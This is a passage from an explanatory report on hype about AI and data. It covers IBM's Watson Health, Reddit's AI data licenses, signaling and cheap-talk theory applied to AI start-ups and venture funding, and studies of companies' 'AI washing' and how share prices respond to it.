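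| January 2022 | IBM sells to Francisco Partners, an investment firm | Undisclosed; reportedly over $1 billion | Watson Health's data and analytics products |

IBM said that with Truven it would hold data on about 300 million people. But a project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas was already in trouble. The center had hired IBM to help build a Watson-based adviser for cancer doctors. University auditors, who did not assess the science, found that the center had spent about $62 million on the project by 2016 and that doctors were not using the system in ordinary care. The system also did not work with the center's new electronic records.

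Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained another product, Watson for Oncology. In 2018 the health news site STAT, citing internal IBM documents, reported that the training had relied on a small number of invented cases and that the product had sometimes recommended unsafe treatments. So IBM's best-known medical product was not trained mainly on the enormous collection of records the company had bought.

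A *Jeopardy!* clue has one right answer, which the host announces within seconds, whereas doctors may disagree about the best treatment for a cancer and may wait years to learn whether it worked. Health records are also hard to combine. Michalec (2025), in *Will the bubble burst?*, quotes the health-data expert Jessica Morley on Britain's National Health Service, which keeps patient data in hundreds of separate databases, in inconsistent formats and under different access rules. When IBM bought several companies, it acquired separate collections of data that still had to be combined.

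The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2021 that Watson Health had annual revenue of about $1 billion but made no profit. If press reports of the 2022 sale price were right, IBM may have recovered only about a quarter of what it had paid.

The data did have value. Truven had thousands of customers before IBM bought it, including employers, insurers and drug companies, and Francisco Partners wanted its main database of insurance claims. But IBM's additional promise, that Watson would find much more in the records, failed. That promise went beyond the public evidence, which showed that Watson could win a quiz but not that it improved patients' treatment.

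### Reddit's licenses

Promoters of data often promise that it will prove useful in unexpected ways, as Reddit's archive did. The discussion website, founded in 2005, had stored its users' conversations about subjects such as recipes and car repairs for well over a decade before AI developers offered to pay to use them for training language models.

In February 2024 Reddit published a prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it first sells shares to the public. Reddit disclosed in it that in January it had signed data licenses worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years, and that it expected at least $66.4 million of this in 2024. Google pays $60 million a year for its license, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas.

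Investors could compare these figures only roughly with Reddit's later accounts, because the company includes licenses in "other revenue". Reddit (2025) reported $36 million in other revenue for the third quarter of 2025. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports $48 million a year later, an increase of about a third. Advertising still brought in almost 95% of Reddit's total revenue of $895 million.

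Reddit's shareholders had also been counting on AI licensing deals that the company had not signed. Its shares fell 21%, their worst drop ever, after it reported second-quarter results without announcing any new deals, even though sales had risen 61%, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). The lack of deals may not explain the whole fall, since investors were also worried about traffic from search engines.

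The licenses may be worth less than they appear if they reduce Reddit's traffic. Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) reported in July that Reddit was debating whether to renew Google's license, because AI in search was taking visitors away. In October Reddit warned that its daily users could fall by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter. If advertising revenue fell by a tenth as a result, Reddit would lose about $85 million a quarter, well above all its non-advertising revenue. The real loss would probably be smaller, because people who log in or use the app account for more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience. Search engines might also have taken the visitors without a license.

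Reddit is also closing free routes to its data while keeping its existing agreements. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports that in March 2027 the company will end its older public data interface, which outside programs use to collect posts. AI developers have less reason to pay for posts they can collect for free.

### A buyer, a price and a use

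Investors could check Reddit's promise because Google had agreed to pay a known price for a known use. A named buyer has judged the data independently of the seller and has money at stake, and the price gives investors a number to look for in the accounts. The use matters mainly to the buyer, who can train a model with and without the data and compare the results. Google's payments confirm that Reddit's data can earn money, but they don't show that it makes AI much better, because they don't include the results of such a comparison.

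IBM's promise of insights from 300 million people's records had no particular buyer, price or use, although Truven's existing business had all three. The new licenses that Reddit's shareholders hoped for had no buyer or price yet. Checking each promise separately is therefore more useful than asking whether a company's data is valuable.

MD Anderson's project failed even though it had a specific buyer, a budget and a defined use. Those conditions made the failure visible after a few years and $62 million, though they did not make success more likely. IBM's broader promise about the value of data was harder to test, and the company agreed to buy Truven for $2.6 billion the same year the MD Anderson project lapsed.

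Public health data may never have a buyer, so the Danish plans need a different check. Their advocates could name a medical decision that the data should improve and a date by which doctors should see the improvement. It is reasonable to ask this of people who want a billion kroner, but requiring it before anyone stores data would be too strict. Researchers have used the Danish registers to study vaccines and autism, although nobody built them for that purpose.

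## Why investors respond to claims they cannot check

An investor looking at an AI start-up can rarely test its technology the way Google could test Reddit's data, by training a model with it and without it. The founders know far more than the investor about how well their technology works, and they usually want the money whether or not it works well. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, often using job applicants as their example.

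### A test that weak firms cannot afford

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compares hiring someone to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer learns how good the worker is only afterwards. Until then, the employer has to go by visible characteristics. Spence calls the ones applicants can change, such as their education, "signals". An employer can infer ability from education only if able people can acquire it with less time, effort or money than others. Otherwise everyone would acquire the same amount, and the employer could not tell them apart.

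Likewise, a signal separates strong start-ups from weak ones when only the strong ones would gain more by sending it than it costs them.

Suppose that one AI firm in five is strong and worth $50 million, and the other four are worth nothing. Claiming to have AI ability is free, so all five firms do it and investors cannot tell which one is strong. The average firm is worth $10 million, so investors who compete with one another will pay $10 million for each. They spend $50 million on five firms that are worth $50 million in total, and break even. The strong firm gets only $10 million for something worth $50 million, while the weak firms share the other $40 million.

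Investors could tell the two kinds of firm apart if there were a public test that cost a strong firm $2 million to pass and a weak firm $60 million. The strong firm would only have to show its system working, whereas a weak firm would have to build one or fake it convincingly. If investors would pay $50 million for a firm that passes and nothing for one that doesn't, the strong firm would take the test and keep $48 million. A weak firm would lose $10 million by passing, so it would stay away.

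The test becomes less informative as faking a pass gets cheaper. Suppose there are 40 such firms, 8 of them strong, and the cost of faking falls to $20 million. In equilibrium, 12 of the 32 weak firms fake a pass. Investors then pay $20 million for each of the 20 firms that passed, because 8 of them are worth $50 million each and the rest are worth nothing. At that price, no other weak firm can profit by faking, and a strong firm keeps only $18 million. Once faking costs $10 million or less, every weak firm does it, and a pass no longer helps investors tell strong firms from weak ones.

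Signals can also be wasteful. In Spence's own example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2, and education costs the better workers half as much. Any educational requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups perfectly, so an employer who demands 1.9 never sees evidence that 1.1 would have been enough. The better workers may end up worse off than if nobody signaled, and so could the strong AI firm. If the test cost $45 million, the firm would still have to take it, because investors would otherwise pay nothing. The firm would then keep $5 million instead of the $10 million it got before the test existed.

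Generative AI has made some traditional signals much easier to fake. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, argue that producing a sophisticated story about a company's AI now takes almost the same effort whether or not the company has any. Nyilasy (2026), in *Ghost Framing Theory*, makes a similar argument about pitches to investors, citing a blind test in which 250 investors and 250 business owners compared pitch decks (the slides founders show investors). About 80% found the decks written by GPT-4 more convincing than those written by people. Choosing between decks is not the same as investing, but if any founder can produce a polished deck in minutes, investors can learn little about the founder from its polish.

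The label "AI company" has lost much of its meaning for the same reason. Walker (2026), in *AI Buzzwords in Your Pitch Deck Will Not Cut It*, reports that half of all start-ups call themselves AI companies. The figure comes from Carta, which makes software that start-ups use to track their shareholders.

### When free statements are informative

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Investors would still be wrong to ignore all of it.

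Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company with a demanding job and an easy one, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and overwhelmed in one above it, she has no reason to lie, so the company can ask her. But if the demanding job pays so much better that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability, and the company learns nothing from her answer. A founder who wants funding whether or not the technology works is in the same position. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* list this as a case where talk can never be informative, because the speaker always wants the same decision.

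Founders and investors often share some interests, however. A founder may want investors to think the company is somewhat better than it is, but not wildly better, because investors would then expect growth it can't deliver, and the next investors might pay less. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a speaker in this kind of situation can still convey something true, but only in vague terms.

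For example, suppose that companies range in quality from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that each founder wants investors to believe a number 10 points too high. Precise claims won't work, because if investors subtract 10 points from whatever they hear, founders will add another 10. But founders can credibly say whether their company is above or below 30. Investors who hear "below" will guess 15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "above" will guess 65. A founder whose company is at 20 would like them to guess 30. The truth leads to a guess 15 points below that and the lie to one 35 points above it, so the founder tells the truth. The dividing line is 30 because a founder whose company is exactly there finds the two answers equally attractive.

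The vagueness depends on how far apart the two sides' interests are. If founders wanted only 2 extra points, they could credibly distinguish up to five ranges of quality, but if they wanted 25 or more, they could convey nothing. This gives an innocent explanation for some vague promises, since "we expect strong growth" may be the most precise thing a founder can say and still be believed. It does not make vague promises reliable, because a founder who can sell shares long before anyone can check the promise has little reason to worry about raising expectations too far.

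Reputation can also give investors a reason to listen to claims that take no effort to make. Spence's model deliberately covers people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. But the chief executive of a listed company speaks to the same investors every quarter, and may lose their trust after missing a target. Reputation works well for claims about next quarter's revenue but poorly for claims about AGI, because the executive may have retired before anyone can check them.

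Lying may have other consequences too. Most theories of communication assume either that speakers can say anything without penalty or that they can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the cases in between, where people can lie but face consequences, such as legal penalties. When the penalties are severe enough to deter lying, silence becomes informative. If an AI company publishes its scores on every well-known test except one, investors can guess that it did badly on that one.

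### A small chance of a trillion dollars

Even an investor who doubts everything a founder says may invest, because of how venture capital makes money. A venture capital fund buys stakes in many young companies and expects most of them to disappoint. If a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of 20 start-ups, twelve might fail, seven might return the original $5 million, and one might return 50 times that amount. The fund would end up with $285 million, $250 million of it from one company. Believing a false promise would cost the fund at most $5 million, but rejecting the successful company would cost it nearly all of its return.

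Investors therefore look for companies that could become enormous. Digital Native's *The Art of Early Stage Investing*, written by an investor at the firm Daybreak, says every one of the earliest investments should be "a potential fund-returner", meaning that it could pay back the whole fund by itself. By that standard, a company with modest plans does not qualify, however likely it is to succeed. Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, as saying that the business model of venture capital "needs to be understood as requiring hype".

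A simple calculation shows why. A company with a 60% chance of becoming worth $10 billion, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected value of $6 billion (the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it). A second company promises to build AGI and has a 2% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion. Its expected value is $20 billion, more than three times as much, although it will almost certainly fail. But the two companies are equally valuable if the second company's chance of success is 0.6%, and if the chance is really 0.2%, its expected value is $2 billion, a third of the first company's.

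Nobody can measure a company's chance of success well enough to base an investment on it. Even if 100 similar companies had tried and all had failed, investors could not be sure whether each had a 2% chance or a 0.2% chance. All 100 would fail about 13% of the time if the chance were 2%, and about 82% of the time if it were 0.2%. In practice, there are not 100 earlier attempts to count, and the companies trying now differ from one another.

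This means that a promise can greatly change how much a company seems to be worth. A speech that raises investors' estimate of the second company's chance of success from 0.5% to 1% adds $5 billion to its expected value, and no later event will show which estimate was right, since failure is the likely outcome under both. The founder of the first company therefore has a reason to describe it as more like the second. But sceptics face the same difficulty, because they have no better way to establish 0.2% than the founder has to establish 2%. An investor who backs an improbable project is not necessarily gullible.

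The calculation leaves out several things that matter to investors, such as how long they must wait and how much more money the company will need. It also assumes a single large investment, but venture capitalists usually invest in stages. They can buy a small stake while they know little, partly to learn more about the company, and decide later whether to invest further.

### Fear of missing out

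The people who choose investments also have careers to protect. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young American AI companies before ChatGPT appeared. One of them said that junior staff at investment firms lie awake at night imagining that they turn down the next Lyft, the ride-hailing company, and hear from the boss five years later, "I would've made a billion dollars". Most start-ups fail, so a junior employee who backs a failure stands out less than one who turns down a famous success.

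This was a founder's guess about what investors feel, and most interviewees could not give a concrete example of how the AI label had helped them. Still, the guess fits the economics of a fund, where missing a winner is by far the most expensive mistake.

Investors may also buy because they expect others to buy. A start-up's early backers profit when somebody else pays more for the company, so what the next investors will believe can matter to them as much as the technology. *Assets need audiences* (2021) uses the term "asset circle" for the potential investors who have been persuaded to take an asset seriously, and applies it to start-ups valued at more than $1 billion. It suggests that financial assets are worthless without such a circle. That goes too far for a profitable company, whose owner can live on the profits even if nobody else wants the shares. It is much closer to the truth for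 a company that loses money and must keep finding new investors to survive.

An investor in this position may encourage exaggeration. One entrepreneur whom Winecoff and Watkins interviewed had worked at a start-up whose venture capitalists "wanted to hype things up" and get a lot of press. A higher valuation in the next funding round would make them look good to the pension funds and other institutions whose money they invested. The entrepreneur thought the company needed slow growth instead.

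Other people's investments can be good evidence, because a respected investor may have seen something that the public has not. But if ten firms invest, nine of them because the first one did, the ten investments reflect only one opinion about the technology.

### How founders adjust their claims

Founders learn what investors want and change their stories to match. *Critical Hype Studies* (Galanos and Belsunces, 2025) includes fieldwork by Michelle Venetucci of Yale University, done in Silicon Valley between 2022 and 2024. Venetucci followed two very young start-ups, one in cryptocurrency and one in AI, whose founders often changed their claims as they looked for a product that suited both a growing market and investors' latest interests. Venetucci concludes that founders believe such claims weakly and drop them when investors put their money elsewhere. Investors in a third start-up, which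 was raising its Series A (typically the first large round of venture capital), based their decision on a chart of its revenue.

Three start-ups are too few to show how common this is, but the order makes sense. The youngest companies have no customers, so investors have little to judge except the story. Once a company has revenue, investors can check whether people are paying. The story and the revenue also work together. EIX's *Hype* (2025) reports that AI start-ups with growing revenue could benefit from bolder claims than other start-ups could.

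Many of the entrepreneurs Winecoff and Watkins interviewed disliked the term "AI" but used it anyway. One called it "just a buzz word". The entrepreneurs checked their systems carefully in private but advertised them in the language investors expected. When two of them presented the science instead, investors dismissed their work as "science projects" or "high school projects". Some entrepreneurs avoided the problem by crowdfunding or by choosing investors who shared their values.

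Some founders and investors try to stand out by rejecting hype. *Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* (2026), based on interviews with 37 people working with AI in New York, found that they contrasted themselves with the "hype-beasts" of San Francisco while profiting from the same hopes about AI. People can sound sober as easily as they can sound excited, so a sober tone alone is no better evidence for an investor than an excited one.

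### Which signals are worth trusting

The table lists six common signals of AI ability, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Signal | Cost to a weak firm | How outsiders can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay or forecast | Almost nothing | Wait for the date, if there is one | Any firm can write the same thing |
| Demonstration | Low if the firm stages it | Use the product themselves | The firm picks the examples |
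| Benchmark score | Low to moderate | Rerun the test, ideally with new questions | The firm may pick the measure or train on the answers |
| Hiring AI specialists | High, and it continues every year | Read job advertisements and staff profiles | Shows effort, not results |
| Signed contract | High, because a customer has to agree | Ask the customer or read the accounts | The customer may only be trying the product, or may own part of the seller |
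| Computing purchases | Very high | Look for data centers and suppliers' sales | A rich firm can buy chips whether or not it can use them well |

Benchmark scores look more objective than they are. One entrepreneur told Winecoff and Watkins that investors and clients wanted to see accuracy of "90% or above", whatever the number measured. If a system fell short when the right answer had to be among its top three guesses, the company could count the top five instead. Another entrepreneur had trained and tested a medical system on deliberately varied data so that it would work for more patients. The company therefore reported lower accuracy than competitors who used easier data. This reverses Spence's condition, because the more careful company found it harder to achieve a high score, and an investor who chose by score would have passed it over.

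Wen and Guo recommend checking a company's claims against its patents, job advertisements, research spending and computing equipment, because these cost much more to fabricate than words. This is sensible, but a high cost alone doesn't show that a claim is true. A billion dollars' worth of chips costs a weak firm as much as a strong one, so buying them mainly shows that the firm has money and confident managers. If investors supplied the money because they believed the promise, the purchase is hardly independent evidence for it.

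Government approval has a similar problem. One of the entrepreneurs found that customers trusted approval by the US Food and Drug Administration more than statistics, so it seems similar to the public test in the calculation above. But the same person thought the agency required fairly little data and that the process was mainly expensive. If approval costs the same for good and bad products, it separates rich companies from poor ones. Another company turned away from AI products that its founder thought could save lives, partly because approval was difficult to get.

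A public release comes closer to the ideal test. When OpenAI let anyone use ChatGPT in 2022, millions of people could try their own questions instead of watching examples that the company had picked. The release was practical because OpenAI already had a good language model, and a company without one could not have imitated it for long. A signed contract is similar, though weaker, evidence if the customer pays full price and renews it, because customers are less likely to renew a contract for a weak product.

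Both are evidence about what a product can do now, but most of the value of a company that promises AGI depends on what it might do later. Spence's applicants know their own ability, and the expensive signal reveals it, but the founders of an AI company may not know whether their plan will work. If they are sincerely overconfident, they will pay for the best researchers and the largest data centers just as willingly as founders who are right.

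## What AI claims do to share prices and funding

Researchers can use share prices to measure how investors respond to claims about technology. They usually calculate an abnormal return, the part of a share's price change that general market movements do not explain. If the market rises 1% on the day a company announces an AI plan and the company's shares rise 3%, the abnormal return is about 2%. The abnormal return shows how much investors changed their opinion of the company, but not whether the claim was true. The most useful studies therefore also check what the company did afterwards.

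### From ".com" to Allbirds

The best-known precedent is from the internet boom of the late 1990s. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied companies that took internet-related names, typically ending in ".com". Their shares earned abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement of the new name. Companies that did little business on the internet gained about as much as those that did a lot. The gains did not reverse in the following months, though the name changes came before the crash of 2000. *Research in Commotion* (Soto, 2025) cites the study as evidence that companies used superficial communication to exploit investors' enthusiasm.

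Something similar happened with blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. In 2017 the drinks company Long Island Iced Tea announced a move into blockchain, and its shares closed up more than 180%. The company lost its stock exchange listing months later, as Fortune (2026) recalled when Allbirds turned to AI.

Allbirds made wool sneakers and had once been worth more than $4 billion. On April 15, 2026, days before it was due to close down, it announced that it would provide computing infrastructure for AI instead. Its shares rose 582% that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It* (2026). Footwear Magazine's *Allbirds Stock Jumped 582% in One Day After Rebranding Itself* (2026) reports that the price went from $2.49 to $16.99, and that the company had been worth $21 million the day before. At the closing price it was worth about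 $143 million, an increase of roughly $120 million.

Later that month the shares were 65% below the day's peak of $24.31, according to Barchart's *How Long Will It Take for a Dramatic AI Pivot to Start* (2026). At about $8.50, they had lost half their value since the first day's close but were still worth more than three times their price before the announcement. By June the company had renamed itself Smartbird and doubled its financing to $100 million, but it had no customers or data centers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*. In September, Piancey (2026) wrote in *The shoe company that pivoted to AI is dying* that the shares had plummeted.

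Allbirds' share price might have jumped even without the mention of AI, because the announcement meant that a company about to close would carry on. The company was also so small that a modest amount of buying could move its shares a long way. Journalists covered the announcement because the shares jumped, and would not have covered one that had no effect, so a few famous cases can't show how investors usually respond to AI announcements.

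### What companies said and whom they hired

Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, studied a much larger group of companies. AI washing means exaggerating or inventing a company's use of AI or investment in it. To look for it, Li compared what US companies told investors about their AI investment ("AI talk") with the AI staff they employed ("AI walk") from 2016 to mid-2024.

Li took the AI talk only from executives' prepared remarks on quarterly earnings calls. These remarks show what a company chose to emphasize, whereas analysts' questions can push executives onto other subjects. Li used software to find the 100 terms most closely related to AI in each year, because the vocabulary kept changing ("generative AI" appeared only in 2023). Li then used ChatGPT to sort the passages containing these terms, keeping those about AI work inside the company and dropping those about outsourcing or partnerships.

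To measure AI staffing, Li used employees' résumés to calculate the share of positions at each company whose descriptions mentioned an AI term. The average was only 0.4%. As a check, Li compared both this measure and the measure of companies' talk about AI with later patents. Companies that increased their AI staff later filed more AI patents, and more valuable ones, but companies that talked more about AI did not.

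Li excluded the information and technology industries to study companies that use AI rather than sell it. Li also excluded companies that never discussed AI or had fewer than 100 employees in the data, which left 721. The results therefore apply to manufacturers, retailers and similar companies that say they are investing in AI. They do not cover AI developers such as Google or Meta, or promises of AGI.

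Companies that talked more about AI did tend to employ more AI staff. But large, well-funded companies did more of both, so Li also compared each company with itself at other times. On average, companies that started to talk about AI more than they used to did not then hire more AI staff than they used to, even two years later. The estimated effects were statistically insignificant and very close to zero, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large effect.

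Before 2019, an increase in a company's AI talk predicted an increase in its AI staff, but this relationship disappeared in the later period.

Li's newest version of *AI Washing*, a conference poster from January 2026, identifies 246 incidents in which a company talked about its AI plans and then hired no AI staff for two years. They were most common in manufacturing and among smaller companies. Li needed two years of later hiring data to identify each incident, so all 246 began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and are not evidence about the boom that followed.

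A company that talks about AI without hiring specialists has not necessarily misled anyone. It may have dropped a sincere plan, retrained its existing staff, or bought AI from a supplier without saying so on the call. Buying AI became much easier once language models were available by subscription, so hiring was probably a better measure of AI investment in 2017 than in 2024. The share of AI staff at each company also changed little over the period, leaving little for talk to predict.

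### How share prices responded

The 2026 poster reports how share prices moved when a company's AI talk rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies. That is a big increase for a typical company, since most earnings calls contained no AI talk that met Li's criteria. The shares gained an extra 0.2% over three days, but this turned into a loss of 1.9% within a year. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI staff had no immediate effect on share prices but came with a gain of 9.3% over twelve months.

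Taken at face value, these figures suggest that investors slightly overpaid for talk about AI and were slow to notice hiring. But the July 2025 paper, which covers the same number of companies and quarters, reports different long-run results. Talk was still associated with a gain of about 1.4% after 360 days, and only companies that talked and then employed no AI staff over the next four quarters lost value, by a little over 1%. The gain from AI staff was about 25% rather than 9.3%.

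One likely reason is that Li changed what counted as talk. The 2025 paper used statements about current AI investment, whereas the poster uses plans, which might well disappoint investors more. In both versions, talk brought a small gain at first and AI staff brought a large one later. But the long-run effect of talk depends on the definition, so neither long-run figure is settled.

It is also hard to conclude that investors eventually punished empty talk, because Li classified companies by what they did after the call, which nobody could have known on the day. Suppose a furniture company announces an AI project in good faith, and then its sales collapse. It cancels the project, hires nobody, and its shares fall. In the data this looks like AI washing followed by punishment, although investors were reacting to the sales. Similarly, the gain from AI staff may partly reflect companies hiring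 specialists because they already expected to grow. Li adjusted for size, research spending and other characteristics, but these adjustments cannot fully capture what managers expected.

Some investors seem to have distinguished companies that hired AI staff from those that only talked about AI. Li found 98 funds whose documents said they invested in AI companies. These funds were more likely to hold a company that had increased its AI staff. They also responded slightly to talk about AI, but that response disappeared when the company didn't then add AI staff. Funds in general showed the same pattern, but more weakly. This fits the idea that hiring is a more credible signal than words.

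### When executives talk most

A 0.2% gain that later reverses is worth little to a long-term shareholder but could be worth a lot to someone about to sell. Li therefore looked at earnings calls held within a week of a seasoned equity offering, in which a listed company sells additional shares to raise money. Companies talked much more about AI on these calls, even though they had not increased their AI staff. The market's response to this talk was about seven times as large as at other times.

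The debate over executives' sincerity needs a test of whether their claims are strategic, and this is the closest so far because it compares the timing of claims with the timing of fundraising. Li calls the pattern opportunistic, but an innocent explanation is possible. A company raising money has to tell investors how it will spend the money, and it can't hire people with money it hasn't yet received. Data on hiring in the two years after the offering would help to distinguish between these explanations.

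Li also compared chief executives whose personal wealth depended heavily on the share price with those who had little at stake. After ChatGPT came out, the first group increased their AI talk by almost a full standard deviation more than the second, and the difference became clear about two quarters after the release. AI staff at the first group's companies grew hardly any faster than at the second's. The two groups had followed similar paths before the release, which makes it less likely that they were already diverging for some other reason. Again, the data end in mid-2024, so a company that took two years to act on its plans would look the same as one that never meant to act on them.

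### The same pattern in China

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, followed about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025. They excluded information technology companies, as Li did, and also financial firms.

Wen and Guo measured how much companies talked about AI by counting AI keywords in reports and presentations. They then had an AI model compare the pictures with the text around them and score them for exaggeration. A diagram that showed how an algorithm worked, with performance figures that matched the text, scored near zero, while a stock image beside grand claims scored near one. They gave keywords more weight when the score was higher. The model's scores agreed fairly well with those of human readers on 500 documents. To measure investment, they combined the quality of a company's patents, its spending on software and data, and the share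 of its pay that went to technical staff. These measures cover technology in general, so a company could score well without investing in AI.

Here too, changes in how much a company talked about AI did not predict its later investment. Among companies that had trouble raising money, more talk was followed by slightly less investment. Wen and Guo classed about 12% of their quarterly observations as AI washing, meaning that the company was in the top 30% of its industry for talk and then below the industry median for investment over the next year. These companies had also been unusually keen to mention blockchain and the metaverse during earlier booms, with no sign that real projects followed. This supports the view that some managers habitually follow whatever investors are excited about.

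An increase of one standard deviation in talk about AI brought a share-price gain of about 1.2% in the days around an earnings announcement. After 180 days, the gain was no longer detectable for most companies, and for those classed as AI washing, the same increase in talk came with a loss of about 7%.

The paper is inconsistent about when this reversal happens. The abstract places it within 180 days of the announcement, but the introduction and conclusion describe gains lasting three to six months, followed by losses between six and twelve months. Shares that were still ahead after six months would not show a loss at 180 days. The table of results measures returns over 180 days, so it supports the earlier reversal. A separate conference paper, *Speculation in the Age of AI*, finds that investors overvalued AI washing for the first three quarters, which would put the reversal later still.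 Saying that the gains faded within about a year is safer than naming a particular month.

Wen and Guo also found that short-term funds bought into companies that talked a lot about AI, including those classed as washing, while long-term funds reduced their holdings in the washing group. This could explain how a price can rise and later fall even though some investors have doubts from the start. As in Li's study, however, the classification depends on what companies did after they talked, so some of the 7% loss may reflect business trouble rather than the exposure of exaggerated claims.

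### More talk and more use

These studies compare companies' words with their actions, whereas *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) examines what the words describe. It covers 33,064 documents that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 2017 and 2025. A keyword search found 26,279 passages about AI. The study counted a passage as "operational" only if it said that the company was already using a particular AI technology for a particular purpose, such as machine learning to direct customers' requests. A passage that only described plans to use AI in this way would not qualify.

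| Passages per 100 filings | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passages about AI | 29.31 | 185.38 | 6.3-fold |
| Describing AI in use | 7.55 | 24.94 | 3.3-fold |
| Share describing AI in use | 25.76% | 13.45% | |

Reports of AI in use more than tripled, but they fell as a share of what companies wrote about AI because everything else grew even faster. The falling share therefore doesn't show that companies were replacing real AI with talk. Karasan describes the reports of use as diluted, not displaced.

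Most of the additional text fell into a broad category of general or unclear passages, which rose from 66% to 81% of the total. The share of passages about planned uses hardly changed, at 7% before and 6% after, and pilot projects remained rare. The general category can include warnings about risk, such as a company's concern that competitors will use AI better, which companies may include on legal advice. How often a company mentions AI is therefore a poor measure of how much it promises.

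The yearly figures suggest that some of the early talk was premature rather than empty. In 2023, passages about AI rose by about 60%, while reports of AI in use stayed flat at just under 9 per 100 filings. Those reports then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Karasan did not test whether the companies that talked about AI in 2023 were the ones that later reported using it.

An AI model sorted the passages and missed almost half of those that described real use. Karasan corrected the totals using a sample of 1,000 passages labeled by a person, though AI helped to review some of the labels. The share of operational passages clearly fell, but the size of the fall is less certain, probably between 6 and 21 percentage points within the same sectors and types of filing. Karasan also treated companies' claims as true, so a company that falsely claimed to use AI would count as using it.

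### Companies that understate their AI

Some companies have reasons to say less about AI than they could, which researchers call "AI hushing". A manufacturer that has found a profitable use for AI, for example, may not want competitors to copy it. *Caught up in the AI rat race* examines whether pressure from technologically advanced rivals leads companies to overstate their AI investment ("AI washing") or to understate it. The study ranks each company against its peers in ten groups, once by how much it writes about its past AI investment and once by how much it invested. A company in the top group for disclosure but the fifth for investment is washing, and one in the opposite position is hushing.

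The study finds that pressure from rivals leads to AI washing, particularly among companies that stand to gain more from the stock market's response. To support the claim that this pressure causes AI washing, it uses breakthroughs in AI and state tax credits for research, both of which put pressure on companies for reasons outside their control.

If some companies rank higher for talk about AI than for investment in it, others must rank lower, even if every company in the group exaggerates. Rankings can therefore show which companies say relatively little about their AI, but not how many understate it in absolute terms.

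Li's data allow a rough estimate of how many companies stay silent about AI. A wider sample of 2,094 companies includes those that had never discussed it. Companies that employed AI staff at some point supplied 52% of the quarterly observations, and those that ever talked about AI supplied only 37%. So at least 15% came from companies that had AI staff but never talked about AI in the way Li measured. These companies were not necessarily hiding anything, since one with two data scientists among thousands of employees may have had more important things to tell investors. Still, a study that includes only companies that talk about AI, as Li's main sample does, will find exaggeration more easily than understatement.

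### Why the results differ

Soto, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, reached a more favorable conclusion about AI talk. Soto scored earnings calls at 4,589 US companies by how closely their language resembled that of the most cited computer science papers of the previous three years. A company would score high for discussing how it trained a language model, but not for merely promising to "embrace AI". Soto separately counted the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning".

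A one-standard-deviation increase in research-like talk brought a gain of 0.24% within a day, almost the same as Li's figure for three days. Mentions of the two phrases had no detectable effect. Research-like talk also came with faster growth, in that year and the next, in Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. The table compares the share price results, each for a one-standard-deviation increase in talk.

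| Study | Companies | What counted as AI talk | First days | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 2026 poster | 721 in the US, excluding technology | Plans for in-house AI | +0.2% | −1.9% within a year |
| Li, 2025 paper | 721 in the US, excluding technology | Current in-house AI investment | +0.25% | +1.4% after 360 days, or about −1.2% if no AI staff followed |
| Wen and Guo | About 2,300 in China, excluding IT and finance | Keywords, weighted by exaggeration in presentations | About +1.2% | No clear effect after 180 days, or about −7% if investment stayed low |
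| Soto | 4,589 in the US, including technology | Similarity to computer science research | +0.24% in one day | No clear effect after 60 days |

In all the studies, share prices rose a little when companies talked about AI in some detail. The rises were much smaller than those for Allbirds or the ".com" names, probably because most of these companies were established businesses that investors already knew well. A few sentences about AI should not change the value of a large supermarket chain by much, for example.

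Li and Soto seem to disagree about whether talk about AI is empty. Li found that it did not lead to more AI staff, whereas Soto found that growth in capital spending, on things such as buildings and equipment, rose by about a percentage point in the following quarter and stayed higher for about a year. Both can be right. Soto's sample includes technology companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia, which have real research to talk about, and an executive without any would find it hard to sound like a research paper. A company can also raise its capital spending by buying servers, without hiring an AI engineer. Soto found no effect on total employment or on sales per employee, even three years later.

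Soto calls the measure an index of AI research and development, but it is still based on what companies say. If many companies hired someone to write more technical remarks, such remarks would become a weaker signal, as in Spence's theory.

The long-run results are harder to reconcile. Soto interprets the disappearance of the gain after 60 days as a sign that investors' enthusiasm was temporary. However, the result does not show that the gain reversed, because an ordinary share can easily rise or fall by 10% or more in three months for unrelated reasons, which would make a permanent gain of 0.24% almost impossible to detect. Li's poster and the Chinese study do report reversals, and both concern companies outside the technology industry, where AI claims may be less likely to lead to anything.

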